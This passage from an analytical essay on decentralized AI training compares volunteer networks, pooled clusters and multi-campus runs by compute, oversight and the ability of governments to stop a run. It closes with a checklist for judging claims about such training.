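The top row doesn't describe a network like Pluralis' either, because machines that share a replica each send only a fraction of the update, and they also send activations, which the calculation leaves out. The 5,000-year figure is therefore a good argument against one unsuitable method, but very little evidence of how fast a well-designed volunteer network could train.

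One reader's comment on Chamath Palihapitiya's newsletter shows this confusion. The reader discusses "the Pluralis number", a projection that internet training will grow 20-fold a year and catch up with the frontier in five and a half years. The reader rightly doubts that this growth can continue, but blames communication rather than a shortage of computing power. They expect the burden of synchronizing over "ordinary internet" to increase with model size and the number of nodes.

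That argument combines features of different networks. Its growth figures match Epoch AI's, where the recent records were set on datacenter servers, but synchronizing over home connections is mainly a problem for volunteer networks. A larger model doesn't always make that problem worse, because a pipeline like Pluralis' works better over slow connections as the model gets wider.

Another reader replied that Pluralis-8B had an overhead of only 1.6 times compared with centralized training, which agrees with Pluralis' own measurements. This is a fair answer to the claim that home connections make training impossible, but it doesn't make the forecast sound, because a network can use its hardware fairly well and still have far too little of it.

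The largest decentralized runs use 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, but these are internet runs, whose organizers have little hardware. The gap is not evidence about a developer that owns several large campuses. Someone who missed this distinction might wrongly conclude that training across several sites doesn't scale, and that power shortages will therefore stop the leading developers.

Another hypothetical mistake would be to cite Pluralis-8B, a volunteer run, as evidence that a coalition of governments couldn't train a strong model. Three national clusters with 5,000 chips each could do roughly 1,000 times as much computing in 100 days as training Pluralis-8B took. They also wouldn't face the problems that held Pluralis back, such as small memories, home internet connections and dozens of partial copies of the model drifting apart. There is serious doubt about whether the governments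 could agree on a schedule and on control of the weights, but a volunteer run provides no evidence about that.

### What governments can see and whom they can hold responsible

In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* argued that governments should still be able to keep track of who trains frontier models. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, told the publication that fears to the contrary were overstated. The article gives several reasons:

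- Only about a dozen companies own datacenters that could together supply enough computing power for a frontier model.
- Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing power.
- Large datacenters, and the fiber between them, require construction projects that are hard to hide.

These are good reasons for confidence about multi-campus runs, but they are much less reassuring about volunteer networks, which have many owners, no cloud provider in charge of the machines and no construction sites. The headline's conclusion may still hold for volunteer networks, but for a different reason. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible. If he is right, governments don't have to worry about frontier training on home PCs because it doesn't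 happen, whether or not they could detect it.

Different developments would undermine each of these reasons, so it matters which one supports the conclusion. A large increase in the number of volunteers would weaken Erdil's point but not the others. Google's 2026 test left Erdil's point intact but weakened another reason. According to Douillard, the method lets a developer train across distant datacenters with much less bandwidth, so new fiber may become a less reliable sign of a multi-campus run, though the datacenters and chip purchases would be as conspicuous as before.

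Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning might make decentralized training harder to monitor, because it needs less communication. For a large developer, that could mean smaller sites and less new fiber, but the same dozen companies would still own most of the chips. For a pool or a volunteer network, reinforcement learning would make scattered machines easier to use. It wouldn't supply the computing power to train a frontier model from scratch, but a group could start from an existing open model, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2.

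Transformer's reasons are hardest to apply to pools. Building many small datacenters may cost billions, but a pool needn't build any, and its members can rent a server for about $50 an hour. Cloud providers' records still help when members rent, but a university or company that uses its own servers may have no provider to keep such records. A very large pool would leave more traces because it would need hundreds of expensive servers during a shortage.

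| | Volunteer network | Pooled clusters | Multi-campus run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can outsiders see? | Public recruitment and software, but no construction | Public recruitment, rental records and sometimes a public blockchain | Large sites, power contracts and chip purchases |
| Who could be held responsible? | Usually one organizer, plus hundreds or thousands of owners | An organizer and perhaps dozens of owners | One developer, from a group of about a dozen |
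| Where can rules apply? | The organizer and the release of the model | The organizer, cloud providers, server owners and the release of the model | The developer, its datacenters and its chip suppliers |
| Who can keep the full model? | The organizer, and volunteers if each holds a replica | Usually every member | The developer |

Rules that depend on the size of a training run also affect the arrangements differently. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The plausible upper end for volunteers in late 2026 is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below that threshold, and only a turnout like Folding@home's would take them over it. A very large pool of clusters could exceed the threshold several times over, but Covenant-72B's training took about a twentieth of the threshold amount. Any run large enough to need several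 campuses would exceed it by a wide margin.

Epoch AI also concludes that if regulators rely on training taking place in large datacenters, what people can train elsewhere limits which models the rules can affect. This is sound, but the limit differs between arrangements. A forecast that combines volunteers with pools would set the limit too high for home computers or too low for rented servers, and a regulator would have to approach different people for each arrangement.

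### The network with no off switch

Kryś and colleagues distinguish runs with a central coordinator from runs without one, and worry most about the second kind. If participants could start, coordinate and continue training themselves, a government that wanted to stop a dangerous run would have no obvious person to contact or machine to switch off. The paper notes that people who work on decentralized AI recognize this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

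The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from different sources. Folding@home, a volunteer project whose central servers handed out the work, is the precedent for the size such a network could reach. INTELLECT-1 shows that computers in different countries can train a model together, but it was a small pool of approved datacenter servers. Operating with no coordinator at all is still only a goal. Someone combining these might imagine a network as large as Folding@home, as capable of training as a pool, and with nobody in charge. No existing network has even two of those features to the degree that would support the concern.

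Actual runs have been easier to stop than that combination suggests. Pluralis alone operated the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B, so switching off its servers would have ended the run. Covenant-72B depended on its validator and on cloud storage. But stopping an organizer does not always end its projects. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, other participants restarted its projects from the open-source code.

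Stopping the training also leaves participants with any copies of the model they already have. This is more of a problem for a pool, where every member may hold a full replica, than for a volunteer network that splits the model. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model at scale still takes specialized computing power, which gives governments another way to intervene. That helps less with a small model, which users can run on their own machines.

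The distinction would also make some of the paper's recommendations more precise. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could cover the networking equipment inside a node, as well as GPU memory bandwidth and latency. Limits on that equipment would affect an eight-GPU server or a large campus, which need fast internal links, but would hardly affect a home PC with one graphics card. A government worried about volunteer networks would therefore gain little from these limits, while one worried about pooled clusters might gain a good deal.

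Kryś and colleagues also recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do by other means. They argue that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models remain far behind the frontier and defenses are adequate. For now, the marginal risk from the models themselves looks small, since an open model trained on a single donor's computing power used five times the compute of Covenant-72B. This risk would grow if the companies and projects that now publish strong models stopped, because pools might then be one of the few remaining sources of such models.

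Forecasts of progress can go wrong in the same way as assessments of risk. Kryś and colleagues, citing Prime Intellect, reported that startups in the field aimed to train models at the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. Prime Intellect released a much stronger model that year, INTELLECT-3, but trained it on a single cluster. Counting INTELLECT-3 as progress toward that goal would credit decentralized training with a result it didn't produce.

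### Networks that change type

A critic could object that these categories are too unstable to be useful. Pluralis-8B mixed gaming cards with datacenter cards. Prime Intellect moved from pooled servers to a single cluster. After Covenant AI's departure, Bittensor replaced pooled training with a contest. If a network can change so quickly, a regulator's or forecaster's label of "volunteer network" may be wrong within a year.

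Networks change, but they can't combine the advantages of every type. Suppose a volunteer network with 10,000 gaming cards admitted 1,000 servers with eight B200s each. By the estimates for late 2026, the servers could do about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days and the volunteers about 3 × 10²⁴, so the volunteers would supply 7 percent of the total. The network would have become a pool for most purposes. Its growth would depend on the price of servers, and most of its computing power would come from at most 1,000 contributors, many of whom would probably rent their servers from a cloud provider.

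Control can change even when the hardware stays the same. If Pluralis handed its servers' tasks to volunteers, its network would be no faster, but nobody could stop it by switching off a few machines. This would hardly matter for a forecast of size, but it could matter more to a government than a tenfold increase in computing power. It is therefore sensible to assess hardware, links, ownership and control separately, and to reassess them when the network changes.

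The objection is stronger against laws that name a category. A rule for volunteer networks would be hard to apply to one that had just admitted a few hundred servers. A rule could instead refer to facts that an organizer can report whatever the network is called, such as the total computation, who can stop the run and who holds the finished weights.

Epoch AI's 20-fold trend included the move from home computers to servers, so anyone extending it in a long-range forecast should state what the next such move would be. Pools could make another jump by moving to whole clusters, but volunteers' computers would contribute nothing to it.

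### A checklist for reading claims about decentralized training

1. Which chips did the work, and how many ran at the same time? The number of contributors, devices or registered accounts doesn't answer this.
2. How fast were the links between nodes, and did each node hold the whole model?
3. Who owned the machines, and would they have been idle otherwise?
4. Who could admit participants, stop the run and keep the weights?
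5. Does a figure refer to total computation or to speed, and is the speed theoretical or achieved?
6. Does the conclusion concern the same arrangement as the evidence? If not, would the result survive the change in memory, bandwidth and number of replicas?
7. Does a growth forecast assume that the network will move to different hardware, and who would pay for it?
8. Does the person making the claim own tokens or shares, or sell equipment, that would gain value if people believed it?
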